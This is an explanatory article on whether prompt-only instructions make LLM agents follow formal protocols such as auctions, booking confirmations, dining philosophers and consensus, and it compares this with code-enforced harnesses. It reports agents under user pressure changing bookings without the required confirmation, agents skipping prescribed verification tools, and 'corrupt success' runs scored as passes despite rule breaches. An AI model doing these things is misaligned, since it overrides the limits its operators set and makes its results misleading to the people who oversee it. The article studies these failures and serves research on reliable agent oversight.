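# Can Natural Language Instructions Reliably Make AI Agents Follow a Formal Protocol?

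## What it means for a prompt to implement a protocol

In computer science, a protocol is a set of rules for an exchange between several participants. It fixes the roles they play, the messages each role may send, the order of the steps and the condition that ends the exchange. Votes, sealed-bid auctions and the handshake that opens an internet connection all have protocols. People design protocols to guarantee some property of the result, such as that nobody votes twice or that the highest bidder wins. The guarantee holds only if every participant carries out its steps.

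For most of the history of computing, the participants in a protocol were programs, and programmers wrote the steps into their code. In *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026) trace protocols for software agents back to KQML, a message language of the early 1990s, and its successor, the FIPA Agent Communication Language, in which every message has formal fields for sender, receiver and content. A large language model can join an exchange with much less preparation. A developer describes the steps in English and includes the description in the model's input, and the model produces the next message. Whether the protocol's original guarantee still holds then depends on how the model behaves, which has to be tested.

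Two current standards are called protocols in a narrower sense. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent connects agents to one another. Both govern how messages travel, while the rules of an auction or a vote belong to the layer above. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) point out in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* that neither standard makes a negotiation that runs over it efficient or hard to manipulate.

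### A protocol as a finite-state machine

*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026), a paper on a software library of the same name for controlling agents, formally defines a protocol as a tuple P = (S, A, s₀, F, δ). S is a finite set of states, A a finite set of actions, s₀ the start state and F the set of final states. The transition relation δ takes a state and an action and returns the states that may come next. An action is allowed in a state if δ is defined for that pair, and any other action is a violation.

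Sikaroudi's small example is an agent that handles refunds. It has five states: start, verified, awaiting approval, refunded and denied. In the start state, the agent can only check the customer's identity; success leads to verified and failure to denied. From verified, the agent can only propose an amount, which leads to awaiting approval. A human then approves or rejects the proposal, and the session ends in refunded or denied. The lack of a direct transition from start to refunded encodes the rule that nobody gets money without an identity check and a human decision.

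The library also rejects badly formed protocols. A protocol must have at least one final state, and final states must allow no further actions. Every defined transition must lead to a state, every state must be reachable from the start, and every state must have some path to a final one. This last condition ensures that a legal way to finish always exists, but not that the agents will take it.

For an exchange among several parties, the state machine also needs a role attached to each action, so that only the auctioneer can close the bidding, and somewhere to keep data such as the bids. Joshi, Singh and Chopra (2026) use a different formalism in *Ahoy*, in which a message becomes legal once its sender has the required information. For example, a seller can quote a price only after learning which item the buyer wants. They prefer this formalism to state machines because it gives the agents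 more freedom over the order of messages. Both approaches define the set of legal next messages at each point in the exchange.

### Agents, prompts and harnesses

*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a model as a learned function from a context to an output. An agent is a process that combines one or more model calls with external interaction. The harness is the system around the model that determines what the model sees, which tools it can call, where state is stored and when the process stops. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) repeats an example from Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

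The prompt is the text that the harness passes to the model. Developers usually divide it into a system prompt, which holds the standing instructions, and a user prompt, which holds the current request. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) lists the interaction protocol and the response format among the things a system prompt should specify, and notes that the agent's code resends the system prompt with every request. A model in a bare loop has no variable that stores the current state of the protocol, as a program running the protocol would. At each call, it has to work out from the rules and the transcript so far where the exchange stands and what the protocol allows next.

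Let h be the transcript so far and s(h) the resulting protocol state. The model draws its next action a from a probability distribution π(a | prompt, h). The protocol requires this probability to be zero for every action that s(h) does not allow. Better wording in the prompt may make an illegal action less likely, perhaps far less likely, but nothing outside the model keeps its probability at zero.

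Developers have three main ways to get an agent to follow a protocol. In the prompt-only approach, the rule is written in the prompt and nothing else enforces it. *FASTRIC* (Jin, 2025) uses this approach for a kindergarten mathematics tutor with three states. The tutor asks the child to choose EASY or HARD, then loops through questions at that level until the child types CHANGE. The tersest version of the prompt barely indicates the states, while the most explicit one has numbered steps, instructions to wait and the word MUST in capitals. Both are prompt-only, because even a capitalized instruction can't prevent the agent from breaking the rule.

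The second arrangement also requires the model to put each message in a fixed format, such as a record with one field for the bidder's name and another for the amount. Software can then read each field directly. But a correctly formatted message can still break the protocol, for example if a bid has every field in place but arrives after the auction closes.

When code enforces part of a rule, the harness blocks, withholds or computes a step, so the model cannot break that part. On each turn, Sikaroudi's library offers the model only the tools that are legal in the current state. In Joshi and colleagues' system, ordinary code called an adapter tracks the state of the exchange, presents the messages that are currently legal and checks the model's selection before sending it. The model still decides which of two quotes to accept, or whether to pay for express delivery.

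Albayaydh and Zhao test three conditions that nearly match these. The first is looser than prompt-only. The agents are told only to negotiate a division both find acceptable, so they have no protocol to follow or break. The second gives them a message schema but doesn't check that they follow it. The third adds software that rejects any message that violates an invariant, which is something that must stay true throughout a run.

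There are also intermediate designs. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) compares a graded series that runs from a checklist in the prompt to a state machine that the harness enforces. In the state machine, a step counts as done only when the agent produces a receipt, such as a tool call carrying the current work-order number; the model's claim to have finished is not enough. However, the model compiles this state machine from a written brief, and the harness enforces the result without correcting the model's mistakes. Code enforces the rule as coded, which may differ from the rule the designer had in mind. For example, one of Sikaroudi's tests checks for the word "yes" in a customer's message, so it would accept "yes, but not that one".

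### A second-price auction, step by step

Suppose three bidders value an item at $40, $65 and $90 (numbers from Albayaydh and Zhao). In a sealed-bid second-price auction, each bidder submits one hidden bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid what the item is worth to them, the $90 bidder wins, pays $65 and gains $25.

Bidding one's true value is the best policy here, whatever the others do. If a bidder has value v and the highest rival bid is m, winning yields v − m and losing yields zero. The bidder's own bid determines only whether it wins, because m is a rival's bid. It wants to win exactly when v is greater than m, and bidding v achieves that. The $90 bidder would gain $25 by bidding either $70 or $500, but would miss that gain by bidding $60. The $65 bidder could win only by bidding above $90, and would then pay $90 and lose $25. Economists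 call such a rule strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting its preferences.

The argument depends on the auctioneer charging the real second-highest bid and on the bids staying secret. A bidder who values the item at $65 and learns of the $90 bid can safely submit $89, which raises the winner's price by $24. The table shows who performs each step when software runs the auction, and when a fourth model acts as auctioneer under written instructions with a harness that only passes messages.

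| Step | Coded version | Prompt-only version |
|---|---|---|
| Bid | Each bidder chooses a number; a form accepts one number per bidder | Each bidder model writes a message that should contain one number |
| Hide | The server stores the bids and releases none before the close | The auctioneer model has the bids in its context, with an instruction to keep them secret |
| Close | A clock or counter stops further bids | The auctioneer model works out that all three bids are in and declares the bidding over |
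| Compare | A sorting routine returns 90, 65, 40 | The auctioneer model reads the bids and names the highest |
| Charge | The program takes the second entry in the sorted list and charges $65 | The auctioneer model writes down the price it has arrived at |
| Announce | The program fills in a template with the winner and the price | The auctioneer model composes an announcement, which may also disclose the losing bids |

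In the coded version, the bidders make the only choice, in the first row. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026), a study of how models behave under different auction rules, gives its bidders the same role. Each model receives the rules and its private value, and returns only a plan and a bid. An experiment of that design can measure how well models bid, but not whether a model would run the auction correctly.

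Combining a prompt with a message format falls between the two columns. In Albayaydh and Zhao's schema, the bid message includes a note that only the auctioneer may see it before the auction closes, and a field for a cryptographic commitment that would expose a later change to the bid. Unless software checks them, the note is just another sentence in the prompt and the field is just a string of characters. Software that checks them when the message is delivered can enforce both rules.

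Long before language models, a dishonest seller who had seen the bids could overstate the second-highest one and charge the winner anything up to the winner's own bid. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) explains that the winner cannot detect this because the two top bids might really have been equal. It recounts how a Connecticut auctioneer charged a trusting elderly customer the full amount of his mail bids on every lot, even where the next bid was considerably lower. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) proves that one form of privacy makes the problem worse. The auction needs the figure of $65 but not the lowest bidder's value of $40. If the protocol hides such losing values from the seller, and each bidder communicates privately with the seller, the seller can always manipulate the winner's payment without detection. Running the auction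 in code keeps an honest seller's auctioneer from departing from the rule by itself, but a dishonest seller can still cheat if the seller controls the code and the bidders cannot inspect it.

### Four senses of following a protocol

Saying that an agent follows a protocol can mean that it understands the rules, executes the steps correctly, is willing to obey, or plays well within the rules. Each of these can fail while the other three hold.

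A model may misunderstand an instruction and still produce the correct result. An auctioneer model might take "second-highest bid" to mean "second-highest distinct amount". With bids of $40, $65 and $90, it correctly charges $65. With bids of $65, $90 and $90, it charges $65 again, although the second-highest bid is now $90. In the first auction, the model carried out every step and did not try to cheat, so a tester who never tries a tie for the highest bid will not find the error.

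An agent can understand a rule almost perfectly and still fail to carry it out. *ICLWorld* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tasks with arbitrary rules, such as an unusual filing convention. Before its first action, each agent answered a multiple-choice question about the rule in a separate branch, so that the answer could not influence the run. On computer tasks with rules taught by video, GPT-6 Astra answered 97.3% of the questions correctly and succeeded in 57.7% of the matching runs. Part of that gap must come from having to operate a graphical interface through a long task, and recognising the right answer in a list is easier than applying it unprompted. Even so, a quiz about the rules is weak evidence of what an agent will do.

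*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) describes a smaller case, without an interface, in which Claude 4.7 Opus had to write text with a palindrome structure and exact word counts. It worked out the structure, drafted, counted and revised, but two of the three pairs were still one word off. An agent running an auction fails in the same way if it explains the pricing rule correctly but overlooks one of forty bids.

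A model's willingness to obey a rule needs a behavioural definition because nobody can observe it directly. An agent is willing if it keeps to the rule under pressure, meaning anything in the situation that favours breaking it, such as profit, an impatient user or a goal that is easier to reach without the rule. Sikaroudi tested this with simulated airline customers and a policy that requires an explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. With cooperative customers, an agent running on Claude Haiku 5.5 got a yes before every change across 50 tasks. When Sikaroudi instructed the customers to push back the first time ("I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking"), the same model made changes without a yes in 29 of 128 task-runs, and gpt-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025, did so in 13 of 50.

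Haiku applied the same rule without error when there was no pressure to break it, which suggests that it understood the rule. The models may still have mistaken impatience for consent, which would be a failure of understanding. Behaviour alone does not always show whether a model misunderstood a rule or understood it and failed to follow it.

An agent can bid badly without breaking the protocol's rules. If the bidder who values the item at $90 bids $60, the bid is a legal message, and the auctioneer can process it correctly through all six steps. The item then goes to the $65 bidder for $60, so the auction fails to give it to the bidder who values it most. Albayaydh and Zhao observed a milder form of this, in which one small Llama model bid its exact value in only 1 of 30 auctions, though the item still went to the right bidder every time. Truthful bidding is provably the best choice in a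 strategy-proof auction, but the proof doesn't guarantee that a particular model will bid truthfully.

### Safety, liveness and conformance

Computer scientists divide the guarantees a protocol can offer into safety and liveness properties, terms Leslie Lamport introduced in 1977. A safety property (the term is unrelated to AI safety) guarantees that some forbidden event never happens. A liveness property guarantees that something required eventually happens, such as the protocol finishing.

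Safety and liveness properties differ in whether a partial run can violate them. If a run breaks a safety property, there is a definite point in it after which no continuation can satisfy the property. For example, once an auctioneer has sent the $90 bid to a rival before the close, no later action can make the bid secret again. With a liveness property, every partial run, however long, has some continuation that satisfies it. An auction that has stayed open for a week has not yet violated the requirement to close eventually. Adding a deadline of ten minutes turns this requirement into a safety property, because an auction still open after ten minutes has already violated it. Experiments with agents nearly always have such deadlines, since the harness stops the conversation after a fixed number of turns.

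The newsletter Computer Things notes that a system satisfies every safety property if it does nothing. Code enforcement by blocking has this limitation. A harness can withhold the tool that changes a booking, but it cannot make the model ask for confirmation a second time. In Sikaroudi's trials with Haiku under pressure, the code-enforced agent never made an unconfirmed change, but it failed 13 task-runs that the ordinary agent passed. In 11 of them, the enforced agent handed the customer over to a human without making the change, after being refused repeatedly, while the ordinary agent broke the rule and made the change.

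Some guarantees fit neither class because they concern several possible runs at once. Strategy-proofness compares what a bidder received with what the same bidder would have received by bidding differently. Full secrecy also requires comparing runs. Suppose the auctioneer model forwards no bids but tells one bidder that competition is stiff. Whether the remark reveals anything about the other bids depends on whether the model would still have made it if those bids had been lower, and a reader cannot determine that from a single transcript.

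Conformance is the narrower question of whether a run's recorded steps match the protocol, regardless of the outcome. A correct outcome does not prove conformance, because different runs can produce the same result. In a sealed-bid, second-price auction with bids of $90, $65 and $40, the $90 bidder should win and pay $65. That result can also occur if the auctioneer model leaked the $40 bid early and nobody acted on it, or if the model copied the price from a worked example in its prompt without comparing the bids. A wrong outcome, such as a price of $40, can sometimes prove a violation, but only to someone who has seen the bids.

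*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) uses the term "corrupt success" for cases where an agent reaches the correct final state while violating mandatory constraints. This happens often enough to distort measurements. In Sikaroudi's first Haiku run under pressure, the agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks, and the benchmark awarded full marks for 8 of them because the database ended up as expected. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with a perfect score on a related benchmark and found many in which a Claude model broke the system's rules by writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message. A score based on the final database does not distinguish that breach, which is probably harmless in most cases, from a harmful one such as changing a booking over the customer's objection.

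Measuring conformance therefore requires a record of the steps and a rule for judging each one. Jin scores the kindergarten tutor by counting correct turns up to the first violation in a scripted 21-turn conversation. Stopping at the first violation suits a safety property because later turns cannot undo it. The score must be interpreted with care because the student's scripted turns also count as correct. A tutor that first violates the protocol at turn 11 scores 10/21, or 0.48, but five of those ten correct turns are the student's.

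## Executing the steps of a written procedure

At a minimum, a prompt-only protocol needs a model to carry out clear steps in order when it has nothing to gain by deviating. An auctioneer model that overlooks one of forty bids fails this requirement, even though nobody cheated.

### Arithmetic with every step supplied

*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) used arithmetic to test whether models follow written steps. Each prompt set S1 and S2 to two input numbers and then listed steps such as S5 = S4 / S2, each computing a new value from earlier ones. The model had to return the last value. The 55,000 procedures ranged from 5 to 95 steps. All 15 models were open-weight, and none had a code tool. The models ranged in size from a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to Kimi K2.5 with 1.1 trillion.

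Averaged over the models, the first answer was correct for 63% of the 5-step procedures and 20% of the 95-step ones. Scores varied widely between models. Over all lengths, Mistral-7B scored 1.5% and gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 60%. Even the large models Kimi K2.5 and gpt-oss-120b each scored more than 55 percentage points lower on the longest procedures than on the shortest.

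Average accuracy fell by a further 23.85 points when steps could use values from up to seven steps earlier, instead of only from the most recent one. An auctioneer model has a similar retrieval problem when the bid it needs is much earlier in the transcript.

Many outputs contained no readable answer, and the share that did contain one fell by about 25 points from the shortest procedures to the longest. Missing answers can therefore explain at most about 25 of the 43 points of lost accuracy. Under-execution, in which the output shows fewer steps than the procedure has, became more common with length in nearly every model. Some models gave premature answers, before writing out any steps. gpt-oss-120b did this often and still had the highest accuracy, but such an answer leaves no record by which to judge whether the model followed the procedure. Models almost never corrected a wrong first answer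 later in the same output.

The arithmetic probably explains part of the decline. Repeated multiplication produced values as large as 10¹⁹⁰, and answers were scored to three decimal places, which leaves effectively no tolerance for error in numbers that large. Accuracy was about 35 points higher on addition and subtraction than on multiplication and division. The program that computed the reference answers also skips any step it cannot evaluate, such as a division by zero, so a model that correctly reports an undefined result can be marked wrong. The prompt also contains contradictory instructions, to show every intermediate step and to output only the tagged answer. Counting votes or comparing bids involves much smaller numbers, so the 20% figure is probably too pessimistic for those tasks.

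### How errors compound

If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any error ruins the result, then all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives from this the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, while one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance of completing 693.

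No single value of p in this formula fits Panda and colleagues' averages. A success rate of 63% at 5 steps implies a p of about 0.91, because 0.91⁵ is roughly 0.63, but 20% at 95 steps implies about 0.98. A model with a p of 0.91 would complete 95 steps about once in 6,500 attempts, and one with a p of 0.98 would complete 5 steps about 92% of the time.

Averaging over unequal models produces the same pattern, so the pattern does not show that models become more careful as they go. Suppose half the runs come from a model with a p of 0.999 and half from one with a p of 0.8. Together they succeed 66% of the time at 5 steps and 45% at 95, which implies a p of 0.92 and then 0.99. Neither model has changed, but the implied p rises because the weaker one almost never succeeds at 95 steps. The real data mix 15 models and several kinds of arithmetic, so this effect must be present. Two other departures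 from the formula have the same effect. Some failures, such as an unreadable answer, are as likely in a short run as in a long one, and some steps do not affect the answer. In one of the published examples, the procedure computes S6 and never uses it.

Sinha and colleagues tested how the error rate changes within a run. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models made almost no errors on the first turn. But even Qwen3-32B, the best of those answering without intermediate reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of getting every turn right through turn 15, and accuracy on individual turns declined as the conversation went on.

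The researchers then edited the transcripts to contain more or fewer wrong totals. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make a mistake on its next turn, even when they counted a turn as correct if it added correctly to a wrong previous total. They call this self-conditioning, and it also affected larger models. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show it. Reasoning also increased the number of additions a model could perform in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 reached 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120. These are 2025 models, and the task is more forgiving than most protocols because the additions can be done in any order.

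### State machines and operating procedures in prose

A protocol also requires the model to look up which rule applies. *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning* (Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) put a complete state machine in the system prompt, with lines such as "From cat, on action red, go to desk", and then sent the model one action per turn. It compared two machines with 80 transitions each. With 40 states and 2 actions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was still in the correct state after 50 steps in every run. With 2 states and 40 actions, it was correct only about half the time, no better than guessing. The researchers suspect that the model struggles to pick one rule out of forty similar ones, but they did not test this directly. If they are right, a protocol written in prose is safer with many small decisions than with a few that have many options each.

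Sending two actions per turn on a smaller machine made accuracy collapse. Letting the model reason first restored much of the lost accuracy, because the model could write down the intermediate state.

The wording of the rules also matters, and more formal wording is not always better. In November 2025, Jin ran the kindergarten tutor 20 times for each combination of three models and four prompt versions, for a total of 240 conversations. The table gives the mean conformance scores, from the tersest version (L1) to the most explicit (L4).

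| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Phi4-14.7B | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.75 |

DeepSeek executed the protocol perfectly in all 60 runs at the three more explicit levels. ChatGPT-5's scores improved up to L3 and then fell sharply at L4. The L4 prompt names the commands as "MORE" and "CHANGE" and instructs the tutor to reject anything else, but the scripted child types "more" in lower case, which ChatGPT-5 often rejected. A run that ends there scores 6/21, or 0.29, although the rejection is arguably a faithful reading of the rule.

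Jin concludes that each model has its own best level of formality. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the four prompts do not state the same protocol. The test script checks that the tutor asks again after an unclear reply such as "yes", but only L4 contains that rule. L1 does not even include an instruction to mark the child's answer. Low scores on the terse prompts therefore partly measure how well a model infers the missing rules.

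In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) gave agents written procedures for business tasks such as classifying dangerous goods. Rewriting the procedures in a stricter style raised the accuracy of DeepSeek V3.2 from 61% to 83%. The stricter version used words like MUST and SHOULD, named the exact tool for each step, gave numerical thresholds and spelled out the edge cases. Adding only the words like MUST and SHOULD had made almost no difference in early trials, which suggests that the other details helped.

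But some of the extra correct answers came from agents that had not followed the procedure. In their main experiment, Schabert and Peters ran 15,475 trials with four open-weight models in July and August 2026. On a task that involved checking business customers, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers bypassed the prescribed verification tools. Kimi K2.5, the strongest of the four, did this in 48% of its correct answers. Across all tasks the figure was much lower, at 2.1% to 4.5% of trials. The agents were under no time pressure, and apparently inferred the answer from the material available to them.

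Schabert and Peters reduced such cases to 0.2–0.3% of trials by having a server release one step at a time. The share of runs that used at least half of the expected tools rose from 76–95% to 95–99%, depending on the model. That is a lenient standard for a protocol, and when they required every expected tool, two of the stronger models, GLM 5 and Kimi K2.5, did slightly worse with step-by-step delivery than with the whole procedure in the prompt.

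### The 2025 dispute over puzzles

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether failures like these show that a model cannot reason. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it with n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with 5 disks, which takes 31 moves, and began to fail at around 8 disks, which takes 255. Its accuracy collapsed at about the same size even when the prompt supplied the algorithm and the model only had to carry out the steps.

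*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the experiments were at fault. One objection was clearly correct: some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and the models had lost marks for not solving them. This does not affect the test that supplied the algorithm, which used other puzzles. Lawsen also argued that long move lists run into output limits, but estimated that a 64,000-token limit allows 12 or 13 disks, and most models failed before 9. Lawsen then suggested that models deliberately cut the list short, and some outputs do include a statement to that effect. But this does not explain well why a model would make a wrong move in the middle of a list, and Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude's first error with 10 disks often came at around move 100 of 1,023.

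Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one, though the number of trials was small. This shows that the models knew the algorithm, but not that they could execute it, because an interpreter would make the 32,767 moves. Sinha and colleagues draw the same distinction and classify the original failures as execution failures.

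Later work split the puzzle into smaller steps. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reports that models asked for a few moves at a time still failed beyond a certain number of disks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a complete solution for 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. Each model call handled one move. The system discarded suspicious-looking responses and kept sampling until one answer led the vote by a set margin. By the compounding formula, a 50% chance of finishing a task that long requires fewer than one error in 1.5 million steps. Voting brought the error rate that low, but ordinary code decided when to make each call and counted the votes.

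### Reasoning, code and current models

Newer reasoning models execute simple chains far better than most of the models in Panda and colleagues' study. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests models on problems that require linking many statements of the form "A is equivalent to B". On the largest problems, GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 were wrong about 1% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning was wrong more than 90% of the time. An error rate of 1% is still high for a step that a protocol repeats hundreds of times.

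Strong models working without tools still fail at harder computations. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on a hidden logical formula built from a long list of terms. The model received the terms recovered so far and 32 rows of data, and had to identify the next term. This required computing the combined effect of all the known terms on each row and cancelling it. The table shows the number of correct answers for each number of known terms.

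| Known terms | GPT-5.6 Sol, no tools | GPT-5.6 Sol, running code | Opus 4.8, no tools | Opus 4.8, running code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10/10 | 10/10 | 6/10 | 10/10 |
| 127 | 3/100 | 50/50 | 3/100 | 49/50 |
| 255 | 1/100 | 44/46 | 0/100 | 49/50 |

The task tests inference as well as the ability to follow steps. A further experiment with two small Qwen models helps separate these abilities. After a model had solved one step by writing and running a program, the researchers left the program in its context, switched off execution and asked for the next step. Accuracy was 0.4% or lower, about what guessing would achieve, so the program did not help these models unless something ran it.

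A model with a code tool may not use it well. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes agents that worked through a computation in their reasoning, reached a confident wrong answer and never called the tool. *Are Tools All We Need?* (2026) reports that when prompts contain distracting material, tools do not necessarily beat plain step-by-step reasoning, partly because calling them adds work. On the very hard questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), models generally did worse with code execution enabled, because they resorted to brute-force calculations that timed out. Finding the second-highest bid does not risk a timeout, because a sorting routine finishes immediately.

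The newest models also lose accuracy over longer sequences, at least on demanding work. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has them write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one event must physically cause the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (working in Claude Code) scored only about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's scores fell least when it worked in Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding harness. Building a plausible physical scene is much harder than following an auctioneer's instructions, so these scores are weak evidence of how often either model would misprice a sale.

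## Reaching agreement and sharing resources without deadlock

When an auctioneer model misprices a sale, a tester can identify the mistake. Other protocols guarantee something about a whole group, and the group can fail even though every agent has made a sensible move. Sharing scarce resources without getting stuck and agreeing on a single value are two old computer science problems of this kind. Researchers have recently tested groups of language models on both.

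### The dining philosophers and the parity rule

In the dining philosophers problem, which goes back to Edsger Dijkstra in 1965, five philosophers sit at a round table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs the forks on both sides to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at the same moment, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour who is also waiting. Computer scientists call this a deadlock. The forks stand for anything that several programs need but only one can use at a time, such as a file.

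The parity rule prevents deadlock by giving the philosophers different instructions. Even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first, and odd-numbered ones take the left fork first. Each philosopher gets the first fork before reaching for the second, and waits if the next fork is in use.

The table shows two steps. Philosophers 0 to 4 sit so that each one's right fork is the next one's left fork. Fork A lies between 0 and 1, B between 1 and 2, and so on to E, between 4 and 0. If two philosophers reach for the same fork, the lower-numbered one gets it.

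| Philosopher | Order of forks | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, then E | Takes A | Waits for E |
| 1 | A, then B | Loses A to 0 | Waits for A |
| 2 | C, then B | Takes C | Takes B and eats |
| 3 | C, then D | Loses C to 2 | Waits for C |
| 4 | E, then D | Takes E | Takes D and eats |

Philosophers 2 and 4 then put their forks back, which frees E for philosopher 0.

Each pair of neighbouring philosophers shares only one fork, so a deadlock requires all five to hold one fork each while waiting for a neighbour's. But philosophers 0 and 1 both pick up fork A first. While one of them holds it, the other has no fork, so no deadlock can occur.

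The parity rule guarantees freedom from deadlock, which is a safety property, but it does not guarantee that every philosopher eventually eats, which is a liveness property. If philosopher 0, whenever it is empty-handed, takes A before philosopher 1 can, and philosopher 2 does the same to philosopher 3 with C, then philosophers 1 and 3 starve.

### Deadlock under a goal, a rule and a round of messages

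In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) gave the problem to five copies of a language model. At each step, every copy chooses to take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds or wait. Ordinary code enforces the physical rules, including the tie-break, and puts both forks back after a meal. The default prompt describes the table and sets the goal of avoiding deadlock and maximising meals, but gives no method. A run counts as deadlocked as soon as every fork is in use and no agent holds two, even though an agent could still release one. Runs that stall until the 30-step limit also count as deadlocked.

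The table gives the share of deadlocked runs under the default prompt, without messages, from 20 or 30 runs per cell.

| Agents | All act at once | Agents take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 60% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 0% |
| Random moves | 13% | 0% |

When all agents acted at once, random moves did better than any of the models, although the gap to GPT-5.2 is within the noise. This is probably because copies of one model reading the same prompt tend to reach for the same side, whereas random choices rarely line up. Making the agents take turns removes this symmetry, and three of the five models then never deadlocked. Claude Opus 4.5 still failed in 12 of 20 runs. In those runs it spent about 36% of its moves waiting, and the agents ran out of steps without ever forming a circular wait.

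Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with all agents acting at once. With the default prompt, it had deadlocked in 27 of 30 runs. With the parity rule in the prompt, it deadlocked in none of 20, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%. The number of meals per step was the same in all 20 runs, which suggests that the agents behaved identically each time, as they would if they were following a fixed rule. The fairness score was the lowest of any condition in the study, which is consistent with the starvation that the rule allows. Hasan and BusiReddyGari do not report how many individual moves matched the rule, so the evidence that the agents followed it is indirect.

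Looser advice also worked. When the prompt suggested predicting what the neighbours would do, and waiting if everyone seemed likely to grab at once, 1 run in 20 deadlocked. When the prompt suggested sometimes waiting a turn or two before acting, no runs deadlocked, but the group ate less than 40% as many meals as under the parity rule.

Letting the agents talk helped only if they could reply to each other. With one round of messages before each move, Gemini deadlocked in 26 of 30 runs, hardly fewer than without messages. With three rounds it deadlocked in none of 20, and with five in 1 of 20. In a single round, all the agents announce their plans at the same time, so the plans can conflict just as the moves would. *AGENTSNET* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of coordination problems for networks of agents, includes a transcript of a similar conflict. Several agents running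 on Gemini 2.5 Pro saw that too many of them had chosen Group 2, and they all moved to Group 3 at once.

Even after three rounds of discussion, the agents made the moves they had announced only 76.2% of the time, yet no run deadlocked. A deadlock requires a particular combination of moves from all five agents, so the group can tolerate some broken promises. A commit-reveal exchange cannot, because its guarantee depends on each party keeping its word. The discussion also took four to five times as many model calls, while the written rule added none.

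Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether a group coordinates. Their figures support only part of this. With the same default prompt, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs and Gemini in 90%, so the model matters a good deal when the prompt contains no method. They tested the parity rule only on Gemini. The result is still encouraging for prompt-only protocols, because five copies of a small 2025 model could carry out a short symmetry-breaking rule when they had nothing to gain by departing from it.

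### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested a task that sounds easier. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has to settle on one number. No agent has a reason to prefer one number over another. In each round, an agent proposes a number with a short public justification, reads the other proposals and votes to stop or continue. The run ends when two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The consensus is valid if all honest agents hold the same number and one of them started with it.

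The agents ran on two small open-weight models from 2025, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Of 600 runs with no adversary, only 41.6% ended in valid consensus. The rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with Qwen3-8B. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs and groups of sixteen in 33.3%.

Most failures were timeouts, and the groups seldom stopped on a wrong result. *Byzantine Consensus in Asynchronous Message-Passing Systems*, by Correia, Veríssimo and Neves, classifies agreement and validity as safety properties of consensus and termination as its liveness property. In those terms, the Qwen groups' failures were mostly failures of liveness, not safety.

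Larger groups did worse here but better in DPBench, where Gemini's deadlock rate fell from 90% with five agents to 10% with ten. These findings are compatible because deadlock and consensus both require every agent to act the same way, and a larger group is more likely to include one that acts differently. A single such agent prevents deadlock among the philosophers but can also keep a group from reaching consensus.

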